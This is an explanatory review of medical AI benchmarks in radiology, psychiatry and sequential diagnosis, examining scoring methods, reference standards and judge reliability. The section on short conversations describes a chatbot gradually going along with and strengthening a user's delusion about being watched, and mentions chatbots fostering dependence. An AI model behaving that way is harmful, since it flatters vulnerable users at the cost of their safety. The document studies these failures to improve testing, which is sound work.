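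For the routine cases, the models received the patient's history alone, the history with key images that a radiologist had selected, or the history with the whole scan as a video. These are the average scores of the four commercial models, which date from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Teaching cases, key images | Routine, history only | Routine, key images | Routine, whole scan (2 frames per second) | Routine, whole scan (10 frames per second) |
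|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.14 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

All four models scored lower with the full video of the scan than with the key images, as did the four open models that could process the video at its full frame rate. A typical routine case had two key images but 163 video frames, so the radiologist who picked the images had already done most of the searching. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking scored no higher with the full video than with only the written history.

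The researchers exported each scan as compressed video with fixed contrast, whereas a radiologist adjusts the contrast to look at different tissues. Some of the drop could come from the video format. But a radiologist had set the contrast to suit the disease, which gave the models a hint they wouldn't get in practice.

The paper's conclusion that the commercial models declined from teaching to routine cases is true of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking, but GPT-4o lost only 0.04 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost nothing. o3 led GPT-4o by 0.33 points on teaching cases but by only 0.02 on routine cases, so a hospital that relied on the teaching cases might have paid extra for a model that was barely better on its own patients. InternVL3-78B, an open Chinese model, improved from 0.48 on teaching cases to 0.75 on routine cases.

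The two halves differ in several respects, so the cause is uncertain. Eurorad's cases are public, and models may have seen them in training. Rare diseases make up 46% of the teaching cases and 9% of the routine ones. To test whether language was also a cause, the researchers had a language model translate the routine histories from Chinese into English. All ten models then scored lower on the history alone, with o3 falling from 0.59 to 0.40. The Chinese text evidently did not lower their scores, although the translation may have lost details the models needed.

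RadM-Bench gives full marks only for answers that name the disease, its location and its cause. The paper describes the scores as below clinically actionable levels, but the benchmark has no human baseline, so nobody knows what a radiologist would score.

### Scoring a written report

Two good reports on the same X-ray can use quite different words. One might say "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax", while another might say that there is a little fluid beside the left lung and no air around it. BLEU-2, an older measure, ignores this because it compares only the wording. It calculates the share of words in the model's report that also appear in the radiologist's, does the same for pairs of neighbouring words, and takes the square root of the product of the two shares.

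| Invented model report | Medically correct? | Words shared | Pairs shared | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." | No, wrong side | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0.71 |
| "Minor fluid in the left pleural space, without air around the lung." | Yes | 2 of 12 | 1 of 11 | 0.12 |

The report with the higher score could lead a doctor to put a drain into the wrong side of the chest.

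*ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) set up a public leaderboard for chest X-ray reports with eight measures, including BLEU-2. SembScore checks whether the two reports agree on 14 types of abnormality. It would also miss the error in the example, since both reports mention an effusion and rule out a pneumothorax. RadGraph-F1 compares clinical terms and the relations between them, so it can detect that "left" describes "effusion". Two other measures use language models to look for clinical errors. GREEN identifies and explains significant ones. FineRadScore lists the corrections that would turn the model's report into the radiologist's, rates each from 1 to 4 for severity, and gives the report the rating of its worst error.

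The choice of measure can greatly change a model's rank. In the ReXrank Challenge, which ended in March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4V ranked 23rd of 24 models by BLEU-2 and 10th by GREEN. BLEU-2 scores wording, so a general model that doesn't write like American radiologists loses marks even where its findings are right.

*Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) reports the challenge's results on 10,000 private studies from 67 American sites. Microsoft's MAIRA-2 wrote reports without significant errors for 92% of normal X-rays but only 42% of abnormal ones. The best model, MedVersa, reached 43% on abnormal X-rays. Under a stricter criterion that allows no error that would call for action, MedVersa's rate on abnormal X-rays fell to 12%.

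The results on normal X-rays are less impressive than they look, because a program that described every chest as normal would do at least as well. They also strongly affect the average over routine work. MAIRA-2's overall rate would be 82% at a clinic where 80% of X-rays were normal, but 52% at one where 20% were normal.

Rankings also varied between sites. MedVersa came first at several sites and between 17th and 20th at three others. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't transfer well between hospitals. Some of the variation may be noise, since most models have very similar overall FineRadScore results and the average site contributed only about 150 studies.

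All these measures treat one radiologist's report as correct, even where the radiologist overlooked something. Judging the model's report against the image avoids this problem. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from Harrison.ai, cites a study of this kind with radiologists at Stanford. MedRAX had the highest rate of invented findings, 53.8%, followed by MAIRA-2 with 19.3%. Gemini 2.5 had a rate of 10.8%, about twice the 5.7% of the company's own model. This rate should appear next to the rate of missed findings, because a report that mentions very little will also invent very little.

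### When radiologists disagree about the answer

A panel of experts is a stronger reference standard than one radiologist's report. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Radiological Society of North America built such a standard for 200 chest X-rays. GPT-4o first extracted the abnormal findings from the reports of 13,735 studies, and a smaller model matched these to 12 labels, such as "lung nodule" and "pleural effusion". Seventeen chest radiologists then reviewed a sample of 1,000 studies, with three radiologists reviewing each study. They saw the X-ray and the suggested labels, but not the report, and rated the labels "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree".

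Wei and colleagues discarded 619 of the 1,000 studies because most of the reviewers did not fully agree with the labels. They picked 200 of the remaining 381, favouring rare findings and patients with several findings. They published 100 of these, and the RSNA keeps the other 100 for its own tests of models. The society's website, RSNA Benchmarks' *Publications* (2026), mentions at least three independent confirmations for each study, but the paper required only two of three reviewers to agree.

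Agreement among the three radiologists, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.622 for the overall verdict. It was about 0.75 or higher for most findings but only 0.484 for airspace opacity, a white patch where fluid or pus may have filled part of the lung. Wei and colleagues call the overall figure substantial, but their method inflates it because they compared each radiologist with the majority of the three, which includes that radiologist's own vote. A radiologist departs from the majority only when both colleagues vote the other way. If all three tossed coins, this would happen a quarter of the time, and kappa would be 0.5 instead of 0. The overall 0.622 is therefore not far above what chance would produce, and the 0.484 for airspace opacity may be no better than chance if the radiologists marked that finding in roughly half of the studies.

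Airspace opacity is also the most common label in the finished benchmark. When a model disagrees with the answer key on this label, its answer may match that of the reviewer who was outvoted. The data show whether all three reviewers agreed or only two, so a tester can score the unanimous studies separately. If a model's errors cluster in the studies where only two agreed, the key may be wrong.

Discarding the disputed studies makes the answer key more reliable, but it also makes the test less like hospital work, where ambiguous X-rays still need a report. Wei and colleagues argue that difficult cases are valuable because they reveal models' limitations, yet their selection removes the cases that experts found hardest to agree on. The suggested labels may also have influenced the reviewers, because it is easier to accept a list of findings than to think of one that is missing.

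### Hard cases and routine work

RadLE and the RSNA set both favour unusual cases, so the patients in the tests differ from those in the clinic. Testers call this spectrum bias. Datta and colleagues introduced it deliberately to find the models' limits. Their results don't show that GPT-5 would misread 70% of ordinary scans or that trainees misread half of theirs.

The selection probably also helped the human experts. Radiologists chose the RadLE cases and included only those with a diagnosis that was clear to them from the image. This excluded any scan that a model could interpret but radiologists usually couldn't. The gap between 83% and 30% is too large for selection to explain much of it, but selection matters more on RadLE 2.0, where accuracy is nearly level.

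Testing a model only on sick patients can hide its false alarms. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* points out that a system that always answers "yes" can beat a radiologist if every case has the finding. When the researchers balanced the set with X-rays that lacked the finding, both radiologists were more accurate than every model. All 200 studies in the RSNA set have at least one finding, so it can't measure how often a model reports disease in a healthy chest.

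False alarms matter most when a disease is uncommon. Suppose a model detects pneumothorax in 90% of patients who have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those who don't. On a benchmark where half the patients have a pneumothorax, 90% of the model's alarms are correct. In a clinic where 2% have one, the model would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct.

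A sample of routine scans, by contrast, would measure false alarms well, but even 1,000 consecutive chest X-rays might not include a single case of a rare disease that a radiologist is expected to recognise. In RadM-Bench's routine half, only 31 patients had a rare disease. With key images, o3 scored 1.15 on those patients and 0.76 on those with common diseases, but 31 patients are too few to show whether it is really better at rare diseases. Testers can combine the two approaches by drawing a random sample for routine work, adding a separate set of rare and dangerous conditions, and reporting the two scores separately.

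## Psychiatry and mental health: tests without a laboratory answer

No blood test or scan confirms depression or schizophrenia, though a blood test may show that an underactive thyroid is causing a patient's low mood. Radiologists who disagree about a shadow on a chest X-ray can order a CT scan or wait for a laboratory result, but psychiatrists seldom have such a check. Raballo, Ravenda and Mira (2025), in *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, point out that psychiatric assessment depends on patients' accounts of their experiences and on the language they use. The clinician interviews the patient, observes how they behave and compares the findings with written criteria. The reference standard of a psychiatric benchmark is therefore usually the judgment of one clinician or a panel, and other clinicians might have judged differently.

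### Cohen's kappa and disputed diagnoses

Suppose two psychiatrists see the same 100 patients, and each diagnoses depression in 70 of them:

| | B diagnoses depression | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A diagnoses depression** | 60 | 10 |
| **A doesn't** | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80% of the patients, but some of that agreement is luck. If each had picked 70% of the patients at random, they would still have agreed on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

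κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

The two psychiatrists' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa also depends on how common the diagnosis is. If each had diagnosed depression in half of the patients, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

In the field trials for DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses published in 2013, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately. Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (which includes dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depressive disorder and 0.20 for generalized anxiety disorder. In the example above, a kappa of 0.28 would mean agreement on 70% of the patients, only 12 percentage points more than chance. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because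 patients told the two clinicians different things.

If the answer key comes from psychiatrist A, and an equally good colleague agrees with A on 80% of the patients, then a model as good as that colleague would also score about 80%, and some of the answers marked wrong wouldn't be mistakes. A model that scored 95% might have learned A's habits or found A's opinion in the notes.

### Textbook cases

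Textbook writers can avoid such disputes by choosing cases that fit the diagnosis well. *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) takes all its material from textbooks and casebooks, mostly on adult psychiatry. It has 11 tasks and 5,188 items. Of the 15 models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in thinking mode had the highest averages. The item counts below come from the preprint (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025).

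| Task | Items | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lowest of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 467 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 70.8 |
| Treatment | 258 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 67.8 |
| Treatment follow-up | 27 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 64.5 |
| Management plan | 337 | 87.9 | 88.6 | 72.2 |
| Clinical approach | 56 | 90.1 | 87.5 | 73.5 |
| Terms and concepts | 326 | 90.7 | 92.5 | 79.3 |
| Series of questions on one case | 32 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 81.4 |
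| Multiple choice | 1,353 | 87.1 | 89.2 | 74.2 |
| Mock exams | 600 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| Matching cases to a list of options | 277 sets | 89.1 | 88.9 | 72.2 |
| Classification: all broad categories right | 418 | 59 | 55 | 25 |
| Classification: all specific disorders right | same 418 | 45 | 33 | 14 |

The total of 5,188 counts the matching questions twice, once in 277 sets and again as 1,037 single questions.

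For the first seven rows, another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated from 0 to 100 how closely each answer resembled the book's, so GPT-5's 88.2 for diagnosis doesn't mean that it got 88% of the diagnoses right. The classification task is stricter because a case may have several diagnoses, and a model gets credit only if it names all of them and adds none. GPT-5 did this for 45% of the cases. In their abstract, Fouda and colleagues describe follow-up and management as particular weaknesses, but GPT-5 scored 90.0 and 87.9 on those. Their results suggest that the main weakness is identifying exactly which disorders a patient has.

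Fouda and colleagues acknowledge that the textbooks are probably in the models' training data. Casebooks, like published case reports, include the diagnoses. The researchers did not paraphrase the items because they thought doing so would make the items less authentic.

They also acknowledge that their judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was one of the 15 models it graded. The scores show no obvious favouritism. Llama and Qwen 3 32B scored about the same on the mock exams (66.5 and 65.3) and on matching (72.2 and 73.1), which a script can check against an answer key. On the seven tasks that Llama judged, it averaged 82.6 and Qwen averaged 85.0. Fouda and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether psychiatrists would have given similar marks.

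### Hospital records

Records of real patients are messier than casebooks. *PsychBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, all now old, on 300 cases from three psychiatric centres in China. The models had to choose each patient's diagnosis from 77 codes, which distinguish subtypes of the same disorder. GPT-4 did best with 56%, and the average was 49%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores.

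The models did much worse at choosing medicines. On average, their first choice matched the reference answer in only 11% of cases. The reference was the drug that had eventually worked for that patient. Psychiatrists often find this drug by trial and error, so even a good psychiatrist might not have named it first, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't the only acceptable answer. Their analysis of the errors is more informative than the match rate. In a third of the errors, the drug conflicted with the patient's current condition. Some models, for instance, recommended antidepressants for patients with pronounced mania, which can make the mania worse.

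Wang and colleagues also asked 60 psychiatrists to diagnose cases and recommend medicines with and without a model's help. Two specialists marked the results.

| Experience (20 psychiatrists each) | Score alone | Score with model | *p*-value | Seconds per case, alone / with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 22.85 | 26.25 | 0.013 | 536 / 293 |
| Intermediate | 26.35 | 27.9 | 0.276 | 337 / 217 |
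| Senior | 29.0 | 30.2 | 0.242 | 524 / 400 |

With the model, the junior psychiatrists did about as well as the intermediate ones did alone. Only the junior psychiatrists improved by a statistically significant amount, but groups of 20 are too small to rule out a modest benefit for the others. The model made almost no difference to how closely the recommended medicines followed clinical guidelines at any level of experience.

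A much larger study, *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gave three models the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients from six Chinese centres. In January 2025, GPT-4 matched the discharge diagnosis exactly in 71.7% of the cases, GLM-4-Plus in 69.3% and GPT-3.5 in 68.8%. GPT-4's accuracy was 78.9% for patients aged 60 or over but 61.0% for those under 18. It was 44.9% for behavioural disorders that begin in childhood.

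The notes probably made the task easier than diagnosing the patients directly. An attending psychiatrist had already interviewed each patient and decided what to write down. The researchers removed the admission diagnosis but left in the names of drugs, and they acknowledge that lithium or clozapine could reveal the diagnosis, since doctors prescribe these for few conditions. GPT-3.5 scored within three points of GPT-4, which also suggests that the notes contained much of the information needed for a diagnosis. The researchers excluded 2,896 of the original 12,819 cases because the records were incomplete or the diagnosis was unclear, and some of those patients must have been among the hardest to diagnose.

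Sun, Yu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for the agreement between two psychiatrists who marked the models' answers against the discharge diagnosis. This doesn't show that two psychiatrists would have given the patient the same diagnosis, so nobody knows how close 71.7% is to the highest score a good psychiatrist could expect.

### Two possible answers or seventy-six

Scores depend heavily on the number of possible diagnoses. *MentalSeek-Dx* describes a benchmark of 712 hospital records covering 76 disorders in 16 broad categories. The 18 models tested were good at choosing the category but failed systematically at naming the disorder. This distinction can matter for treatment. Depression and bipolar disorder are both mood disorders, but an antidepressant that helps with depression can trigger mania in bipolar disorder.

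In *LingxiDiagBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models choose among two, four or twelve diagnoses, so random guessing would be right 50%, 25% or about 8% of the time. The twelve-way version is closer to clinical practice, because a psychiatrist doesn't know in advance that the patient has one of two disorders.

According to LingxiDiagBench's *About the benchmark*, the test consists mostly of 16,000 synthetic consultations in Chinese, modelled on health records, along with 1,709 verified cases from the Shanghai Mental Health Center. In one part, the model reads a finished consultation. In the other, it conducts the consultation with a simulated patient, so it can fail by asking the wrong questions. Synthetic consultations avoid the privacy problems of real ones and are easy to produce in large numbers. But a program that writes a patient's lines from a record will tend to include what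 the record contains, while a real patient may hide or forget the decisive symptom. The diagnosis is also no more certain than the one in the original record.

Accuracy can be hard to interpret even when a test has only two possible answers. Bowthorpe (2026) reports in *AI could speed up psychosis assessment process, says study* that researchers at Oxford and King's College London tested 11 models on interview transcripts, and some identified people at high risk of psychosis with about 80% accuracy. How good that is depends on the share of interviewees who were at high risk, which a kappa would take into account.

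### Rating symptoms in an interview

Before making a diagnosis, a psychiatrist has to decide which symptoms the patient has. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with the AMDP system, a list of 100 features common in German-speaking psychiatry. The features include blunted affect (a reduced show of emotion) and motor restlessness. The rater marks each feature as absent, present or not assessable.

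For the paper, which appeared in July 2026, a trained actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in three interviews of about half an hour each. Ten models received the transcripts, while the 108 clinicians, most early in their careers, watched one or more of the videos. To set the reference standard, three senior psychiatrists who teach the system rated each video separately and then discussed it until they agreed on every feature, which took about three hours per video.

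| Interview | Clinicians, average (range) | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 79% (36–89%) | 81% |
| Mania | 68% (37–83%) | 76% |
| Schizophrenia | 58% (36–79%) | 60% |
| All three | 68% (36–89%) | 72% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview also reached 72%, and the other eight models scored lower. None of GPT-5.1's three leads over the clinicians was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Lenz and colleagues warn that choosing the best of ten models in its best configuration inflates the result. The figures are for single symptoms, and the Central Institute of Mental Health, which led the study, stresses in *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* that they don't measure diagnostic accuracy.

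GPT-5.1's 72% comes from a majority vote over three runs, while the clinicians' 68% is an average of individual scores. Using the clinicians' most common rating for each feature would have raised their accuracy to 77%. That rating differed from the experts' on 69 of the 300 features, compared with 84 for GPT-5.1. Hospitals can't have 40 clinicians rate every patient, but the comparison suggests that much of the clinicians' error was individual variation. Any two clinicians agreed on only 65.4% of the ratings, and some of that agreement would be due to chance.

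Lenz and colleagues emphasize that the clinicians and GPT-5.1 made different mistakes. Clinicians tended to mark a feature as present or absent when the interview didn't contain enough information, which accounts for 44 of the 69 errors in their majority ratings. GPT-5.1 chose "not assessable" 28 times for a symptom that the experts had marked as absent, compared with three times for the clinicians' majority. But GPT-5.1 also made the clinicians' typical mistake 33 times, so overuse of "not assessable" explains only some of its errors.

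Part of GPT-5.1's caution was justified, because a transcript doesn't show how a patient moves or looks. Nine of the 100 features depend on observation, and in the schizophrenia interview GPT-5.1 got all nine wrong. Without them, its accuracy on that interview would have been 66%.

The researchers then simulated having GPT-5.1 settle disagreements between two clinicians. It gave the experts' answer in 69% of the disputed ratings for depression, 71% for mania and 52% for schizophrenia. Choosing one of the two clinicians at random was right 41% to 46% of the time, but this is a weak comparison because at most one of two conflicting ratings can be correct. Board-certified clinicians, a better comparison, scored 63%, 68% and 59%. GPT-5.1 therefore did better than they did on depression and mania and worse on schizophrenia, though only three board-certified clinicians had rated the schizophrenia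 video.

### Why a post is not a diagnosis

Song, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *MentalBench* that existing mental health benchmarks rely largely on social media data. Such data are plentiful, and people describe their feelings in their own words, but no clinician has examined the writers. Researchers may label a post "depression" because it appeared in a depression forum or because its writer claims to have the disorder. Fouda and colleagues warn that such labels are unverified, oversimplify symptoms and may reflect fashions in self-diagnosis.

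Suppose someone writes on a depression forum, "Haven't slept since Sunday, quit my job, and for once I feel amazing." A test that labels posts by the forum they came from would label this one "depression". A psychiatrist would suspect mania and ask how long this had lasted, whether the writer had taken any drugs and whether it had happened before. None of those answers are in the post. The test would count "depression" as correct, so a model that suspected mania would lose the mark.

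Posts also contain shortcuts, such as mentions of a therapist or a dose of sertraline. A model that relies on them would miss people who have never sought treatment, even though they may need screening most. A high score on such a benchmark is evidence that a model can predict where a post came from.

### Support and suicide risk

Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts needs a good reply more than a diagnosis, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Tests of support check whether the model notices the danger, asks about it and directs the person to suitable help. The reference standard is clinicians' opinion of what a good reply contains. Later events, such as suicide attempts, would be a poor substitute even with real patients, because they are hard to predict. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which clinicians predicted suicide attempts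 better than chance but missed many and raised many false alarms.

CounselBench, from 2026, uses single questions from an online counselling forum. A hundred mental health professionals rated answers by GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini and human therapists. They rated the models well on several qualities but often flagged safety problems, especially medical advice that a chatbot shouldn't give. Language models grading the same answers gave higher ratings than the professionals did and missed some of these problems.

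VERA-MH tests suicide risk in 90 simulated conversations of 20 turns, with models from three companies. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), licensed clinicians who rated the conversations with its rubric agreed with one another most of the time, and the model judge agreed with their consensus even more closely. Bentley and colleagues reasonably treat this agreement as essential to the benchmark's validity, but it isn't sufficient, because it shows only that clinicians and the judge apply the rubric in the same way. Simulated users can't show whether people are safer with a chatbot that scores well, which is a question of criterion validity.

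SIM-VAIL tests nine chatbots with 30 adversarial user profiles, and ends each conversation after ten turns or as soon as the chatbot meets the criteria for failure. The MindBench.ai platform profiles mental health tools, covering privacy and conversational style as well as clinical reasoning.

*DistressBench*, published in October 2026, has 718 tasks about suicide and self-harm. The user sends one message in 299 of them and exactly three in nearly all the others. Clinicians wrote the rubrics and the reference replies. The ranking of models hardly changed when the researchers weighted the criteria equally or used a different panel of judges, but it did change with reply length, a problem HealthBench also has. The researchers also had clinicians label the safety of each turn in a conversation, but found the labels unreliable. If clinicians can't agree on which replies are unsafe, a score based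 on their labels will be unreliable too.

### K-Bench

K-Bench, from September 2026, covers more models than any of these. Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models from 14 providers in 125 configurations, which differed in their instructions and amount of reasoning. Each configuration talked to the same 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. Of these patients, 160 were at risk of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or more than one of these. GPT-4o played the patients and also graded the conversations.

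GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 98.96 out of 100, but the leading configurations were only about 0.01 points apart. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for handling risk, 96.11, while the weakest configuration scored 52.39. The results don't include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. Nearly all the models were supportive and respectful, but they differed most in risk exploration, with scores from 22.1 to 93.1. Risk exploration means asking about things like whether the person has a plan, how immediate the danger is and what might protect them.

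Instructions to act like a therapist didn't reliably help. They raised the risk score in 24 of 61 comparisons and lowered it in 37. The average change was +0.11 points, but the score of one small model, IBM's Granite 4.0 H Micro, rose by 17.91 points. Without that model, the average would have been about −0.2. More reasoning lowered the score in 21 of 30 comparisons.

Six clinicians rated 151 of the conversations to check the judge:

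| What they rated | Clinicians agreed with each other | Judge agreed with clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of suicide risk | 65.7% | 77.5% |
| Clinical judgement | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Risk exploration | 82.1% | 87.0% |
| Ethics, support and other conduct | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| All scored items | 89.4% | 94.2% |

Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians did. But the two columns measure different things. The consensus is steadier than any one clinician, so it is easier to agree with. Suppose that each clinician matches the consensus on a share *c* of yes-or-no items and that their errors are independent. Two clinicians agree if both match the consensus or both miss it, so

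*c*² + (1 − *c*)² = 0.894, and *c* = 0.944

By this estimate, a single clinician would agree with the consensus 94.4% of the time, about as often as the judge does. That is a good result for the judge, but it isn't evidence that the judge is better than a clinician.

The percentages also include agreement by chance. Nearly every configuration got full marks for clinical judgement, with an average of 99.8. If two raters each passed 99% of the items at random, they would agree on 98% of them. The 87.0% for risk exploration is more informative, because the models differ there. Agreement on the severity of suicide risk was low, which resembles the DSM-5 results. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, such as high and imminent, but in a clinic the choice between those levels can decide whether a patient goes home.

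The simulated patients are harder to validate. Vowels and colleagues compared the patients' language with 50 conversations between real users and a mental health chatbot called Amanda, and found considerable overlap. But the Amanda studies had excluded people at risk, so the comparison covered only simulated patients who weren't at risk and doesn't show whether GPT-4o talks like a suicidal person. The team keeps the simulated conversations private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't examine them. Two authors list Kivira Health as their affiliation, and one has since moved to OpenAI, which made both the judge and the model with the highest overall score.

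### What short conversations miss

A model that is nearly always safe in a one-turn test can still give at least one unsafe reply in many long conversations. If 99% of its replies are safe and the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 replies in a conversation are safe is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Over 200 replies it is 13%. The real figures could be better or worse, because failures aren't independent. For example, a model that accepts a false belief early in a conversation may keep building on it.

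A model can gradually strengthen a user's delusion over a conversation. Suppose a user complains about a car that parks outside the house every night, and the model sympathizes. Ten messages later, the user has found a pattern in the number plates, and the model helps look for more. By the twentieth message, the user believes the driver is sending threats. Each reply might look friendly and helpful to a grader who saw only the message before it, so a test has to include the whole conversation and penalize the model for going along with the delusion. PsychiatryBench doesn't test this, as Fouda and colleagues acknowledge, and delusions are not among the four risks that K-Bench scores.

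Vowels and colleagues found that even 20 turns were too few for the model to reach safety planning or a referral in some conversations, especially those with several risks. The scoring treats steps the model didn't reach as not applicable, so a slow model loses no points for them. A longer test would show whether it ever reaches them.

Rapport is difficult to test with simulated patients because they follow a script or a set of instructions. K-Bench uses disclosure schedules, which help give every model the same opportunities. But real people decide what to reveal partly by how the last reply made them feel, and they can close the app. A model that asks every question in the rubric, one after another, might score highly for risk exploration but cause a frightened user to leave. Clinicians can judge from a transcript whether the tone seems warm, but they would need to ask the user whether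 it helped.

Dependence on a chatbot takes even longer to appear. Each reply that comforts a lonely person may be good on its own, even if the person gradually stops calling friends, and no single conversation would reveal that change. K-Bench tests one conversation per patient through the companies' programming interfaces, whereas consumer chatbots may remember earlier conversations. That memory could make a user more attached, but it could also help the chatbot detect the pattern. To measure dependence, researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks or months and record how much time they spend with the chatbot and with other people.

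## Diagnosis step by step, and the comparison with physicians

Whoever writes a vignette has already done much of the diagnostic work by deciding what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to stop looking. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King of Microsoft AI says in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

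A doctor needs some idea of what might be wrong to ask good questions, and should choose tests whose results differ between the likely diseases. Suppose two diagnoses, X and Y, seem equally likely. If a test is positive in 90% of patients with X and 80% of patients with Y, a positive result raises the probability of X from 50% to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If the test is positive in just 10% of patients with Y, the probability of X rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. At some point, another test is no longer worth its cost, delay and risk, and the doctor has to settle on a diagnosis.

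Accuracy depends heavily on the information available. In 2025, *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* reported results on 104 difficult cases that the researchers revealed in stages. With only the history and physical examination, Claude 3 Opus named the right diagnosis in 42.2% of cases and o1-preview in 40.2%. Adding basic laboratory and imaging results raised these figures to 54.5% and 53.9%. The models received these results without asking for them, so the study didn't test whether they would have ordered the right tests.

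### Early tests of information gathering

Older models were poor at gathering information. In CRAFT-MD, a 2025 benchmark by Johri and colleagues, one language model plays a patient, using a vignette as its script, while the model being tested asks the questions. GPT-4 was much less accurate in these conversations than on the written vignettes.

In a *Nature Medicine* study, Hager and colleagues (2024) tested language models on the records of 2,400 patients with one of four common causes of abdominal pain, such as appendicitis. The records came from MIMIC, a database of patients at a Boston hospital. The models, all based on Meta's Llama 2, had to request examination findings, laboratory results and scans. They diagnosed the patients less accurately than physicians did and often failed to order the tests recommended in guidelines. The models could also change their diagnoses when they received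 the same information in a different order.

### How SDBench works

Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, tests the same skill on harder cases and puts a price on every test. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built it from 304 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published between 2017 and 2025. Each record describes a difficult patient whom hospital physicians discussed at a teaching conference. An encounter goes as follows:

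1. The physician or model under test reads a summary of two or three sentences.
2. On each turn, it asks questions, orders specific tests or commits to a diagnosis, which ends the encounter.
3. A "gatekeeper", OpenAI's o4-mini, has the full case file and reveals only what the request would have uncovered. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results.
4. A running total records the cost. A series of questions counts as one visit, costs $300 and ends when the agent orders a test. Tests have the prices that a large American health system published in 2023.
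5. A judge, OpenAI's o3, compares the diagnosis with the published one and rates it from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because at that level the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

The gatekeeper invents a plausible result when the case file doesn't contain the requested one. In the first version it replied "Not Available", which revealed that the agent was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, objected to eight and found none that gave away the diagnosis. That is reassuring, but a true leak rate of 0.6% per reply would also be consistent with finding none in 508. Physicians received about 14 replies per case, so at that rate 8% of encounters would include a leak. Such leaks could help physicians as well as models.

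The judge also agreed closely with physicians, who graded 112 of the same diagnoses and disagreed with it on five. In four of those, they thought its grade was too strict. The check matters because the judge, o3, also powered Microsoft's own system in the 2025 tests and could have graded its own answers too leniently.

### An invented encounter

The case and test prices in this example are invented. The summary reads: "A 44-year-old man was admitted because of four weeks of fever, sweats and low back pain. Antibiotics brought no lasting improvement."

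| Turn | Request | Gatekeeper's reply | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Tell me everything about his history." | Refuses because the question is too broad | $300 |
| 2 | "Has he travelled or eaten unpasteurised dairy products?" | Two months ago he stayed in a farming village and ate fresh goat's cheese | $300 |
| 3 | Blood count and MRI of the lower back | Normal blood count; inflammation in a joint between the spine and the pelvis | $1,800 |
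| 4 | "Is anything else painful or swollen?" | One swollen testicle | $2,100 |
| 5 | *Brucella* antibodies and blood cultures | Strongly positive antibodies; the cultures grow *Brucella melitensis* | $2,280 |
| 6 | Diagnosis: "brucellosis" | – | $2,280 |

The published diagnosis is *Brucella melitensis* infection with inflammation of the joint. The judge would probably give "brucellosis" a 4, because the disease is right but the joint inflammation is missing, and the case would count as solved. "Bacterial infection of the spine" would probably get a 3 and count as wrong.

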